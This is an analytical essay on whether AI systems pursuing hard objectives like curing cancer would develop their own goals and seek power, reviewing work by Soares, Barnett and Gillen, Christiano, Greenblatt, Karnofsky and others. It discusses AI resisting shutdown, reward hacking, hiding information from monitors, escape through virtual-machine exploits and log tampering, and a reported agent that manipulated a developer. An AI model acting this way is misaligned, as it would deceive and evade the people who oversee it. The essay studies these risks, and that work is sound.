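Soares's second claim, which he said he supported with even less argument, was that an AI must pursue some target to do well on long tasks, but that target need not be the one its developers trained it toward. Evolution selected early humans for leaving descendants, but the humans it produced wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Pursuing those things usually led to descendants until people invented birth control. Training might similarly produce an AI whose targets overlap with the intended one only under training conditions. By the time its developers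 noticed, the AI would excel at getting around obstacles, and it would treat their attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

That last step is the weakest. While looking for a cancer cure, an AI learns to get around toxic compounds and broken equipment. It would resist being shut down only if it also treated its operators' decisions as something to get around. One commenter noted that a chess program plans well toward checkmate but does nothing to stop you from flipping the board. If the program wants to win in Soares's sense, we can infer little about real-world behaviour from such wanting. If it doesn't, long-range planning is possible without wanting.

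Soares's best answer is probably that a chess program models only the board, whereas an AI that manages a research programme has to model its staff, including the people who can switch it off. It could therefore see a shutdown as an obstacle. Whether it would act on this depends on what else it wants. A later reviewer of the post observed that a person can want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that the second want can prevail when the two conflict. The reviewer thought designers could also avoid the problem in principle by building the AI's wants so that betrayal never looks attractive to it in a new situation, or people could decline to build systems that pursue long goals by themselves.

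### The restatement of 2025

The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, which repeats the argument with medical examples and treats them more cautiously. It says an AI could "possibly" cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist through difficulties and without planning its own experiments. The disease might yield to some simple drug discoveries, and future AIs might have better intuitions about drugs than people do. Cancer seems more likely to need an AI that deeply understands human biology and can do things far beyond present scientists, though "it seems hard to be sure". The text is confident only about ageing, where it says the AI would have to be dogged and strategic.

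This is a substantial concession, since cancer is the usual example of a hard objective. If good intuitions about molecules might be enough to cure one of the diseases, then even the claim that the AI itself must steer isn't certain to hold for every objective that people have so far failed to reach. The text relies instead on the argument that companies will keep pushing their systems toward harder problems, which will make the systems more driven whether or not any particular disease requires it.

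It also points to humanity's own record, in which many people give up at the first sign of trouble, but tenacious individuals and institutions are responsible for most big achievements in science and engineering. Institutions complicate the lesson for AI, because an organisation can be tenacious even if most of its parts are not very tenacious. A hospital can pursue a cure for fifty years even though its employees go home at five and change jobs every few years.

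### What makes a task hard

Two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Gillen (2024), give the fullest version of the argument in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They consider AI systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, either replacing the human researchers or at least speeding them up dramatically. They calculate that an AI that made research thirty times faster would be doing 97% of the work. Their argument does not cover an assistant that only doubled a laboratory's speed.

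They call a task hard if it has four properties:

- **A large search space.** There are a great many possible sequences of actions, and only a tiny share of them succeed.
- **Definition by outcome.** People can describe success but not the actions that lead to it. Telling someone to bake a cake and leaving them to work out how is closer to this than giving them a recipe.
- **Novelty.** The AI has to do things that it did not do in training.
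- **Diversity.** The obstacles differ so much that overcoming them takes a wide range of skills.

Longer tasks tend to have the second property. The commenter dxu argued in *dxu's shortform* that as a task gets longer, the possible sequences of actions become so numerous and complex that it is hard to usefully limit them except by describing the outcome they should lead to.

Barnett and Gillen then ask how a system could cope with so many obstacles. It might store a response to each one in advance, or work out a response when the obstacle appears. Suppose a project could meet any of a million obstacles and will actually meet fifty. Working out responses as needed means solving fifty problems instead of a million. This advantage shrinks if developers use the same system for a hundred thousand projects, because each stored response can be reused, and language models do store a great deal. But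 this objection doesn't affect a second version of the argument, which concerns entirely new classes of obstacle. Nobody can have stored responses to those, but a system that keeps aiming at the same outcome can at least try to understand a new obstacle and work out a response.

They also reason by induction that if an AI has overcome a hundred obstacles while pursuing some goal, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. They conclude that an AI able to do hard tasks will behave approximately like a consequentialist, choosing actions for their outcomes. It may still handle some obstacles and be defeated by others, just as a walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from being knocked over.

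"Novelty" in this argument means something different from novelty in the novelty claim. A strategy can be new to the AI and still be a kind of method that people had in mind. One of the argument's examples is a fusion rocket designer who tests a supplier's steel, finds it poor, and renegotiates or switches to another supplier. The designer didn't foresee the bad steel, but responding to it in these ways is ordinary engineering.

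### Goals about outcomes and constraints on conduct

Barnett and Gillen distinguish two things that can guide a system: goals about how the world ends up, and constraints on how the system behaves along the way. They define both using mutual information, written MI, which measures how much learning one thing tells you about another. Its usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their condition for a goal about outcomes is, in words:

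MI(early actions; whether the goal was reached | later state of the world) ≤ ε

The bar means "given that you already know", and ε is a small number. So once you know how the world ended up, knowing what the system did earlier barely helps you judge whether it reached its goal. For example, if a chess program's goal is to checkmate its opponent, you can see from the final position whether it succeeded, without knowing the first ten moves.

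The condition for a constraint on conduct swaps the roles:

MI(later state of the world; whether the constraint was kept | early actions and states) ≤ ε

Once you know what the system did and in what circumstances, learning the eventual result gives you almost no further evidence about whether it kept to the constraint. If the rule is that the first ten moves of a game must be legal, you can check this from the record of those moves. Seeing the final position wouldn't help you judge their legality, though it would help a great deal in working out who won.

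Most real objectives combine the two. Barnett and Gillen's example is winning at chess, which requires both legal moves and a checkmate. Such a goal can fail the first condition. Suppose that half of the games ending in a particular checkmate position had an illegal move among the first ten. Someone who sees only the final position then has one bit of uncertainty about whether the win was proper. The record of the early moves removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit rather than nearly zero.

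In cancer research, too, the number of patients who recover is an outcome, while getting their consent before a trial is a constraint on conduct. The kidnapped test subjects in Soares's example might recover just as well as volunteers, so an AI whose only goal was recoveries would have no reason to prefer volunteers unless kidnapping made success less likely.

The definitions depend on what counts as the state of the world. A complete description of the world after a chess game would include the memories of people who watched it, and these would reveal an illegal move. If the description is complete enough, nearly every constraint on conduct becomes a constraint on the outcome. Barnett and Gillen say their definition works better if the later state includes only the facts relevant to the goal, but someone then has to decide which facts are relevant.

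### Shallow and deep constraints

Barnett and Gillen warn that many of the constraints people might add to a system's goals to make it safe would not hold. They call a constraint shallow if it is easy to state but fails when something searches hard for a way around it. For example, an AI forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Similarly, a rule against only the recognisable ways of killing people would do little to stop a determined murderer, which is why the law defines murder by outcome, intent and causal influence.

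A deep constraint keeps serving its purpose in new situations. One example is "don't manipulate this person", which Barnett and Gillen think is most naturally represented by an outcome, such as whether the conversation made the person's beliefs less true. So a safe system would have to care about many outcomes besides its task, and someone would have to get all of those right too.

How easily a constraint fails depends partly on where it sits in the system. A chess program can't get around the rules of chess, simple as they are, but a general agent given a written instruction can still take the forbidden actions. The risk also depends on whether the agent cares about the rule's purpose or obeys the rule while looking for loopholes. A conscientious doctor searches hard for a treatment, but she doesn't look for ways to get a signature from a patient who hasn't understood the consent form. The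 argument about loopholes assumes that the AI will search for ways around the constraint, but an AI's need to overcome obstacles in biology doesn't show that it will.

Barnett and Gillen accept much of this. They write that their conclusion does not mean powerful agents must pursue outcomes "by any means necessary", and that constraints on behaviour "are not ruled out". They see danger when an AI has a different outcome goal from the one its developers intended and also lacks some of the constraints its developers intended. They expect this to happen because training by observed behaviour specifies goals very imprecisely. That claim is about how developers make AI, and could be false even if everything they say about hard tasks is true.

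Their analysis of hard tasks therefore gives much more support to the claim that such systems can steer toward an outcome than to the claim that they will take resources at people's expense. A system that reliably gets around unforeseen obstacles must be good at finding actions that lead to an outcome, but those actions need not include taking people's resources, and the system's constraints may rule that out.

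### Christiano's reply and Kokotajlo's answer

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares's 2023 post that Soares was confusing two senses of wanting. Suppose a system is very good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" Its answers will take account of obstacles, and if you connect it to equipment that carries them out, you will probably get X. But if it can answer the same question about Y equally well, it has no attachment to X. It is using a general skill at working out the consequences of actions, and you control its target by changing the question.

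Christiano argued that the usual case for AI risk depends on people being unable to control what an AI wants, and unable to test it. He objected that the argument shifts between two meanings of "want". It first defines wanting so broadly that anything able to complete a long task must want to complete it, then relies on a narrower sense in which an AI that wants something will undermine your tests and safety measures.

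He did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want the reward itself, or something that accompanied reward throughout its training. On this view, the danger grows with general competence and has no special connection to long tasks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, replied that Soares's definition of wanting was fine as it stood. He said that wanting comes in degrees, and that a suitably prompted language model inside a program like Auto-GPT already wants things to some extent. He thought it was important whether people can see and control what the model wants, but that this was a separate question and did not belong in the definition. In his view, people should first establish that skill at long tasks goes with wanting, and then argue about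 whether the wants will be transparent.

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less about how such systems behave than about what to call that behavior. Kokotajlo agreed that the outlook would be fairly good if people could choose an AI's wants through the prompt and read its reasoning as it worked, and if this remained true up to human-level AI and beyond. Christiano agreed that language-model agents adapt to obstacles. But Christiano's objection does weaken the inference from long tasks to danger. It makes the argument depend entirely on Soares's second claim, that an AI's target will differ from the one people asked for, which Soares supported least.

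Christiano's swap of X for Y could also be run as an experiment. Researchers would change the request and check whether all of the system's effort goes to the new target. If some effort still served the old target, that would be evidence that the system wants things in the sense that matters for risk. If all of it went to the new target, that would be reassuring but not decisive, since a system with a hidden aim might answer every question well for as long as doing so helped that aim.

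Another commenter suggested drawing a box around part of the system and asking what goals that part has. A language model that only answers questions may have none. But the whole agent, including the program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next action, may pursue a target persistently. Both descriptions can be correct. People can change that persistence more easily if it comes from the surrounding program, which they wrote and can read, than if it comes from the trained network.

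### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined the exchange on Christiano's side and described a way to train an AI that might keep the two senses of wanting apart. Suppose you want the AI to complete projects that take six months. A person reviews what the AI did in each hour and rates how good those actions seem for the long-term objective, instead of waiting for the result and rewarding success. The AI would then learn to take actions that a reviewer finds sensible. It would resemble an employee who thinks only about the next hour while a manager worries about the following year, and who may not be pursuing the organisation's long-term objective.

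Researchers call this process-based supervision, as opposed to outcome-based supervision, which rewards only the final result. It gives the AI much more frequent guidance, since a six-month project at forty hours a week provides about a thousand hourly ratings but only one final result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that models performed better with feedback on each step of a mathematical solution than with feedback on the final answer alone. OpenAI also saw a safety benefit, because the method directly trains the model to reason in ways that people endorse.

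Mathematics is an easy case, because a competent reader can usually tell whether a step is valid. Even so, *Rewarding Progress* (2025) reported that collecting human ratings for every step does not scale, and that training on automatic ratings had so far brought limited gains. It proposed rewarding each step by how much it raises the chance of reaching a correct answer. This may work better, but it gives up much of what Greenblatt wanted, because the reward does not depend on whether a person would approve of the step. A step that helps in an objectionable way would also score well.

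In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system gets credit for an early action if it leads to higher rewards later. An AI trained this way on hourly ratings could still learn to spend the first hour making the reviewer easier to please for the rest of the week. To prevent this, developers can reinforce each step based only on its own rating and ignore what happens afterwards. In one version of this method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), all the foresight comes from the person who judges whether a step is promising.

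This removes one incentive but doesn't determine what goals the AI will end up with. It might learn to pursue the reviewer's approval, or something that merely correlated with good ratings. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* notes that any change to the rewards also changes the chance of such unintended goals, and offers a more speculative argument that rewarding steps might reduce that chance somewhat.

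Hourly ratings may make the AI perform worse. Greenblatt acknowledged that they would often favor actions other than the best ones for reaching the long-term objective, and said it was unclear whether the penalty would be immense or tolerable. Reviewers can reward only what looks sensible to them, so if an excellent experiment looks pointless for the first three months, the AI will learn not to propose it.

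If hard objectives require unexpected routes, an AI trained on reviewers' approval of its methods should do worse than one trained on outcomes, because reviewers approve of the kinds of method they recognise. If ordinary methods, applied faster and in greater quantity, are enough to cure a disease, the AI trained on approval should lose little. If the cure depends on a kind of method that no reviewer would think sensible, that AI should fail where the one trained on outcomes succeeds. Developers could in principle test this by training two otherwise similar systems in the two ways and comparing them on the same long projects, though waiting for the outcomes of many six-month projects would be very expensive.

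### Reinforcement learning on long tasks since 2024

Christiano, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt were arguing about models that got most of their ability from imitating human text. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Developers have since used similar training for agents that carry out long tasks on computers. The rewards often depend on a final result a computer can check, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests.

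Language-model agents have become much better at long tasks and try again when something fails, so the observation Soares started from is out of date. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* cites o1 as an early case of driven behaviour and stresses that it arose in a model trained to solve general puzzles, not specially trained to hack. On the steering claim, this is what Soares predicted.

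It also weakens Greenblatt's reassurance, as he predicted. He thought the language-model agents of 2023 were safe from hidden aims partly because people had engineered their persistence through prompts and surrounding programs, and he warned that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo likewise doubted that an AI's wants would stay transparent under such training. Christiano's own account gives further cause for concern, since he expected training that rewards success in many kinds of tasks to produce a desire for reward.

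Christiano's distinction still applies after the new training, however. People still direct these agents mostly by telling them what to do. The same model will debug a program or plan a holiday, persisting toward whatever target the request names, as Christiano described. An agent can be far more persistent within each task than GPT-4 was without having any aim that carries over from one task to the next.

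The two sides also did not agree beforehand on what would count against them. In 2023 one commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. The commenter was 85% confident that, if this happened, models as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Another replied that defining "tool-like" was almost the whole disagreement and would take substantial scientific progress. Without an agreed measure, each side can claim that a more capable agent supports its view.

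Reinforcement learning on outcomes has also made the missing constraints a more urgent problem. If a test checks only whether a program works, an agent that wrote the program honestly gets the same reward as one that found the answer in a file it was not supposed to open. Unless developers also penalise the second route, training will favour whichever succeeds more often.

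## Whether ordinary research can stay ordinary

If rewarding results pushes an AI away from the expected route, developers could try training it to copy a good scientist instead. In late 2022 Soares discussed this possibility with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) summarises the exchange, and Soares reviewed the summary in full. They agreed that pushing AI systems to do ever more creative things mainly by rewarding outcomes would end badly. Such systems would learn to gather resources and keep their options open, but would learn to avoid harmful acts only where an overseer could catch them. They disagreed about whether imitation would be much safer. Soares thought good enough research requires habits of thought that can lead an AI well beyond research.

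### An AI that imitates a researcher

Karnofsky imagined a simple training procedure that he considered close to the safe end of what people might try. Developers train a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 to predict text. Both men assumed, for the sake of argument, that this makes the model capable of replacing today's best alignment researchers. The developers then use a little reinforcement learning, perhaps ten training episodes, to make it act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would. The model has to keep doing what Alice would do even when it faces questions and insights unlike any it saw in training.

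They agreed that a fully faithful copy of Alice would be safe, because she pursues some instrumental goals but would not do anything monstrous for the sake of her research. The open question was how an imperfect copy would behave. Karnofsky said that if the procedure had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, people might get lucky with the first such systems, since more realistic procedures share its key features. If the chance was 10% or less, he said, people would need a large advance in something like reading an AI's internal workings.

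The two called an AI dangerous if it was powerful enough to disempower people, aimed at instrumental goals such as control of resources, and did not reliably avoid "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as releasing a bioweapon. Reliably avoiding such actions is a low standard, because an AI could meet it without sharing human values in general.

Soares was about 85% confident that the procedure would fail. He predicted that the model would pick up enough instrumental goals to be dangerous long before it learned to reliably avoid terrible acts.

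### Where research runs out of instructions

Suppose Alice studies a neural network by working out what its neurons do, one at a time. A model that has seen a team analyse ten neurons could learn to analyse a thousand. But when Alice has finished, she has to decide what to do with her observations, and neither her plan nor her past behaviour gives much guidance.

Soares thought the model could then do one of two things. It might do things that only look like Alice's work, such as decoding the first neuron again. Or it might predict her real next step, because it has learned the general patterns behind it: getting a comprehensive picture of the problem, gaining knowledge and options that could be useful later, and finding and removing obstacles. People do these things all the time, so the training text contains many examples. Only the second kind of model is useful, and Soares expected the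 same patterns to make it remove obstacles to whatever goals it ends up with.

Soares put particular weight on reflection. A researcher has to keep asking what she is trying to do and why, and Soares found it hard to separate adjusting a research agenda to fit one's larger goals from revising those goals. A person may think through what she has always believed she cared about and decide that she cares about something else. He meant only that the AI would develop new concepts and start thinking in new ways, as human researchers do, not that it would have to rewrite its own code. If an AI does this and works out what it "really wants", people need some specific reason to expect the answer to suit them.

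### Asking why, and how else

A commenter on Karnofsky's post gave an example of the mental move that Soares seemed to have in mind. The commenter had spent several weeks trying to prove that a probability distribution over the detailed state of the world, given a summary of it, must take a specific form, but it turned out not to. The next step was to ask why that form had seemed useful, perhaps because of some of its properties, and then to look for another way to get those properties. A more general form might have slightly weaker versions of them.

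When an approach fails, whether it took an hour or several years, researchers go back to what they wanted from it and look for another way to get it. If a cancer drug turns out to be toxic, a chemist asks what the drug was meant to do, perhaps block a certain protein, and looks for another molecule that does the same. Researchers only need to do this when nobody has a correct plan at the outset, which is usually the case with a hard objective.

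An AI could also apply the move to its own instructions. The commenter imagined asking it to work out corrigibility, which means letting people correct a system or switch it off. If the AI found that corrigibility is impossible as people first defined it, it would ask why it wanted corrigibility and how else it could get what it wants. If it wants what its developers want, this is what a good colleague would do. If its goal only approximates theirs, it will tend to find loopholes where the two goals differ.

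The same could happen in a drug trial. Too few patients volunteer, so the AI asks why it wanted volunteers. If its answer is "to see what the drug does in a human body", it will think of other ways to get human bodies, and it ends up kidnapping test subjects, as in Soares's example. Every step before that is sound research practice. The AI's mistake is treating consent as a means of getting data. Asking what a step was for could therefore lead an AI from an expected route to an unauthorised one, but only if it treats its permissions as means to something else.

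### How much reflection research needs

Karnofsky's first disagreement was about how intensely a system must pursue instrumental goals to do alignment research. He could imagine a system that was dumb in many ways, and not especially reflective, doing alignment research of any quality. His own picture of how creative work happens did not involve such intense pursuit of those goals.

The commenter with the mathematical example also gave Soares's argument less weight, because the two disagreed about what slows research down. Soares thinks the main bottleneck is noticing that your picture of a problem is wrong and letting go of it. The commenter thought it was finding useful, correct pieces of a picture among exponentially many possible ones, after which replacing the wrong parts is fairly quick. If so, an AI could greatly speed up research just by being good at finding those pieces, though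 it would still have to make the risky move sometimes. The commenter still considered Karnofsky's training procedure "pretty doomed", because it could fail in many separate ways.

Soares said his confidence came partly from playing a game in his head. One player proposes a way the AI goes wrong after training, the other points to a situation in the training data that would have corrected it, and they go back and forth. He and Karnofsky each expected to win. Soares conceded that the moves are all made up and that it is hard to agree on whose are less plausible, so the game gives an outsider little reason to believe either of them.

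Another reader objected that leading scientists don't seem to have done much philosophical self-examination, yet few of them are dangerous. Most do normal, incremental science, and the reader thought an AI should do the same. Soares's remarks to Karnofsky contain a partial answer. He observed that most individuals don't invent enough to transform anything, but that societies that do that much new thinking usually go through large cultural changes. An AI that did decades' worth of a whole field's work might be more like the society than like an individual scientist. But this shows only that new knowledge and new values tend to arrive together. Wealth, war and migration also change values, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from research.

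Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes current AI as excellent at prediction within existing frameworks but not set up to replace them. It gives the example of electromagnetic theory, which implied waves that nobody had yet detected and that later became the basis for radio. A system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted those measurements perfectly and never found radio. If that is right, an AI that stays within ordinary science may be safer, but it will not achieve objectives that depend on a new idea.

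People and AI could divide the work. One commenter suggested that an AI could apply existing insights on a vast scale. Human researchers could use the results to form new insights, which the AI would then apply. People would do all the thinking that goes beyond the AI's training. This seems a realistic way to keep research ordinary, provided the people can keep up.

### Learning to avoid terrible acts

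Soares's other premise was that an AI learns to avoid terrible acts much more slowly than it learns to pursue instrumental goals. Alice never murders anyone to fund her research, but in her circumstances murdering strangers for money would be a poor strategy even if she secretly wanted to fill the world with paperclips. So a model that attributes the wrong goal to her can still predict her behaviour, and training on her behaviour will not correct that error.

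Once the AI moves beyond its training, it can also notice when a faulty way of gaining knowledge or options isn't working, and fix it. But it may never notice through its work that it has learned a faulty version of "don't do anything terrible". Avoiding terrible acts also gets in the way of other goals, so Soares expected constant pressure toward versions that follow the letter of the rule and not its spirit.

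Karnofsky disagreed here too. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough, because the AI only has to avoid egregiously awful things, not build an ideal future. He admitted he couldn't define "egregiously awful" simply. Making a poisonous chemical is fine in some situations and appalling in others, so an AI has to learn the difference from examples and might get it wrong in a new situation.

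A language model learns from far more than Alice's conduct, including people's accounts of temptations they resisted when nobody was watching, so it has plenty of material for recognising a terrible act. One commenter proposed using this knowledge as a check. The AI would regularly summarise its plans, and a language model would judge whether most people or experts would find them obviously unintended or dangerous. But the proposal assumes that the AI reports its plans honestly, and a model can recognise a terrible act without being disposed to avoid it.

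Karnofsky thought the first disagreement might matter more. If he came to believe that useful research requires deep reflection or great ambition, he would expect such research to take the AI much further from its training, and he would be much less hopeful that the AI would keep avoiding terrible acts.

### Who decides what the AI learns

Barnett and Gillen reach a similar conclusion without relying on reflection. The obstacles in hard science are varied and unforeseen, so overcoming them requires facts nobody has discovered and skills nobody has invented. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. Discoveries also build on one another. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out how nerves carry signals by putting electrodes inside a nerve fibre, which they could do because someone had noticed that some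 squid have extremely large nerve fibres.

Someone must therefore keep deciding what the AI should learn next. To do this well, a person would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, so research would go little faster than she could think. If she just approves whatever the AI suggests, the AI is in effect directing its own learning, although she can still refuse anything obviously harmful.

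The appendix gives an example of an AI assistant that almost instantly completes a task that would take a human four hours, then reports back. To speed research up thirtyfold, a person working twelve hours a day would need 360 hours of work from it daily. That is ninety tasks, or one every eight minutes. In that time she has to understand the last result and choose the next task. Developers could wipe the assistant's memory after each task to stop it planning further ahead, but it would then spend every task catching up. If they let it keep its memory, it can plan over much longer periods.

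Less ambitious projects allow much more time for each task. A twofold speed-up requires six tasks a day, or two hours for each. The choice about memory is also less stark than it looks, because an assistant can pass written notes to its next session, and people can read them. Barnett and Gillen warn that an AI could learn to hide information in its writing, but checking notes is still easier than reading a neural network.

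Learning can also undo what training seemed to achieve. In another of their examples, an AI learns to solve puzzles and could hack the program that checks its solutions. Its developers penalise hacking and hope this has given it something like a moral constraint, but it may instead have learned the false belief that hacking doesn't work. An AI with that belief behaves like one with the constraint until it discovers that hacking does work, and then it may start to hack. For this to happen, the AI only needs to be good at correcting its mistakes, as any scientist must be. It doesn't need to do any philosophy. How often training produces a false belief instead of a constraint is an empirical question.

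### Escape and routine work

Barnett and Gillen also ask whether an AI with its own goals would find escaping its developers' control much harder than doing the research they assign it. Escape and research require many of the same skills. Scientists and people looking for security flaws both have to infer how a complicated system works from limited, indirect evidence. The AI might persuade a sympathetic researcher to tell a government that the AI is worth stealing. Or it might exploit a flaw in the virtual machine that runs its experiments, then tamper with the logs. A long project gives it many opportunities to learn about the security measures and wait for a lapse.

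They grant that close monitoring makes escape much harder without hindering research much. They conclude that escape would be "incredibly difficult", but not clearly much more difficult than the hard tasks people want done.

However, a laboratory can test ten thousand compounds and lose only time and money on those that fail, whereas an AI caught in its first attempt to escape may never get another. Even if an escape were no harder to plan than an experiment, the AI could not learn to do it by the same trial and error, though it would only have to succeed once.

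The comparison concerns what an AI could do. Barnett and Gillen expect an attempt because they argue separately that training gives AI systems the wrong goals. An AI has already shown some of the skills, though. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that an Anthropic agent had invented fake identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. This happened during an unusually permissive test of its hacking abilities, and no known harm resulted.

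### Research inside ordinary institutions

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes probably the best-known case that AI will change the world through ordinary institutions. It concerns technology in general. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they summarise its thesis that a long causal chain separates more capable AI from any effect on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so institutions have many chances to shape both. They say this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system.

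Curing cancer fits this description well, because finding a promising molecule does not give an AI control over the drug's manufacture, trials or approval. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) similarly criticises writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

A recent engineering project shows how such outside limits can work. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, examined the claim with three colleagues. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the code or the logs. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat, so the developers added measures against cheating and ran the task again. The final system included an agent to detect and prevent cheating.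 The work may have stayed ordinary partly because people noticed the apparent cheating and acted to prevent it. The reviewers also noted that simple operating systems are common student projects, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents can build new kinds of software. They did count it as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

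In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also question the common view that AI will greatly speed up science as it enters every stage of the work. They worry that AI makes papers much easier to produce without necessarily making breakthroughs easier. This counts against the hope of curing cancer simply by doing much more ordinary research. It does not follow that an AI would seize resources instead, since the cure might just take a long time.

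*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology* from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, and that people can rely on controlling systems they have not aligned. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't an argument against the essay's claims.

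A more serious difficulty is that, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology before using it to cause harm. Their point is about people who misuse AI, but it would also apply to an AI agent acting without permission. Regulators and hospital boards slow down only the authorised route. The slower that route is, the more an AI that cares about little except the number of cures stands to gain by going around it. Institutions can keep research ordinary only if the system accepts their decisions or cannot evade them.

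### What would change each side's mind

Karnofsky tried to name observations that would settle his first disagreement with Soares. He thought Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained with methods similar to those of early 2023 did really useful alignment research, at least some of these systems seemed silly in important ways or showed little sign of reflecting on their goals, and humanity was still around. The research would count as useful only if an AI was the main contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker items on a list of well-known alignment papers. The paper would also have to come from real wrestling with the problem, not from a trick.

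Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if people used AI heavily in research and AI was often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, yet nothing comparable had appeared on alignment. He could not propose a similar test for his second disagreement with Soares, who expects the failures to come in situations too exotic to observe beforehand.

Some of this can be checked as of October 2026. Humanity has survived, and people use AI heavily in research and engineering. But the condition about training no longer holds, because developers now rely much more on rewarding results, which both men considered dangerous. A good alignment paper from one of today's models would therefore not be quite the surprise that Karnofsky described. It could still count against Soares's first premise if the model did the work without much reflection or pursuit of instrumental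 goals, because that premise concerns what research requires however the AI was trained. Such a model is harder to find now that agents work independently for long stretches, since steady progress on a long task is itself some evidence of the patterns Soares described.

Whether automated alignment researchers produce good enough work depends on who judges it. Soares told Karnofsky that people had often placed hope in alignment work that Soares considered obviously hopeless, so he was less optimistic about getting a clear signal. Karnofsky foresaw that he might find the AI's papers impressive while Soares did not, and that each would then think he had been proved right.

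## What the theorems on power-seeking show

Karnofsky and Soares could not settle their disagreement because each relied on intuitions the other did not share. Theorems depend on their assumptions instead, and over the past decade several researchers have proved theorems about when an agent gathers resources or keeps its options open. None is specifically about hard objectives. They bear mainly on the taking claim, that an AI's methods would include taking resources or power at people's expense.

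### An agent that doesn't care about a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the world as a set of regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the possible strategy with the highest total value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what the agent will do in a region where people live if that region's final state doesn't affect the total.

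Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if two conditions hold. First, the agent has a course of action there that returns the resources it uses, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy that went into making it. Second, the resources the agent gains would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them.

The result extends to agents that care a little about the region. Suppose the agent's best result elsewhere is worth 10 points without the region's resources and 14 with them. If events in the region could change the agent's score by at most 3 points, every optimal strategy still takes the resources. If they could change it by 5 points, the theorem doesn't establish whether every optimal strategy does so.

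The paper's toy example is a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with 1s in some regions counting for more than 1s in others. If a region counts for nothing, the agent destroys all of the region's bits, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. If the region counts for something, the agent still destroys its bits or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 remains. So people would not be safe just because an AI cared about the place where they live, since its idea of a good state for that place might differ from theirs.

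These results hold for an agent that always finds the best strategy, which the two researchers acknowledge means assuming it is more or less omniscient. The agent also values only how the world ends up. The model leaves out constraints on conduct, such as getting consent before a trial, unless someone writes them into the description of the final state. The theorem counts both collecting sunlight in an empty desert and robbing a hospital as taking resources. It shows that an agent would take resources from people only in cases where the agent cares too little about the people in a region and can get more by taking from them than by dealing with them.

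Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a superintelligent machine with no preferences about people would have reason to collect the energy available on Earth's land. An average square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds another 100 million or so in plants and other living matter. They find it hard to believe that such a machine would use up more resources collecting this energy than it gained, even if there was far more energy elsewhere.

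### One outcome now or three later

The theorem doesn't establish how many goals would make an agent behave like this. Later theorems address this with a count of goals, which a small example can illustrate.

An agent can take outcome A now, or it can move to a hub and choose among outcomes B, C and D one step later. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw each outcome's value independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If waiting doesn't reduce an outcome's value, the agent should go to the hub unless A is the best of the four. A has a 25% chance of being the best, so the hub is the better choice with probability 75%.

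Suppose each step of delay multiplies an outcome's value by g, a number between 0 and 1. The hub is then worth g times the best of B, C and D. Since A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range is that number. The best of three such draws averages 0.75, so the hub is better than A with probability 0.75g. That is 67.5% if g is 0.9 and 37.5% if g is 0.5. When g is below two-thirds, most goals favour taking A.

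When researchers say that agents "tend to" go to the hub, they mean that the hub is the better choice for most possible goals. They aren't predicting what any particular agent will do. For example, an agent that values A at 0.95 and the other three at 0.2 always takes A.

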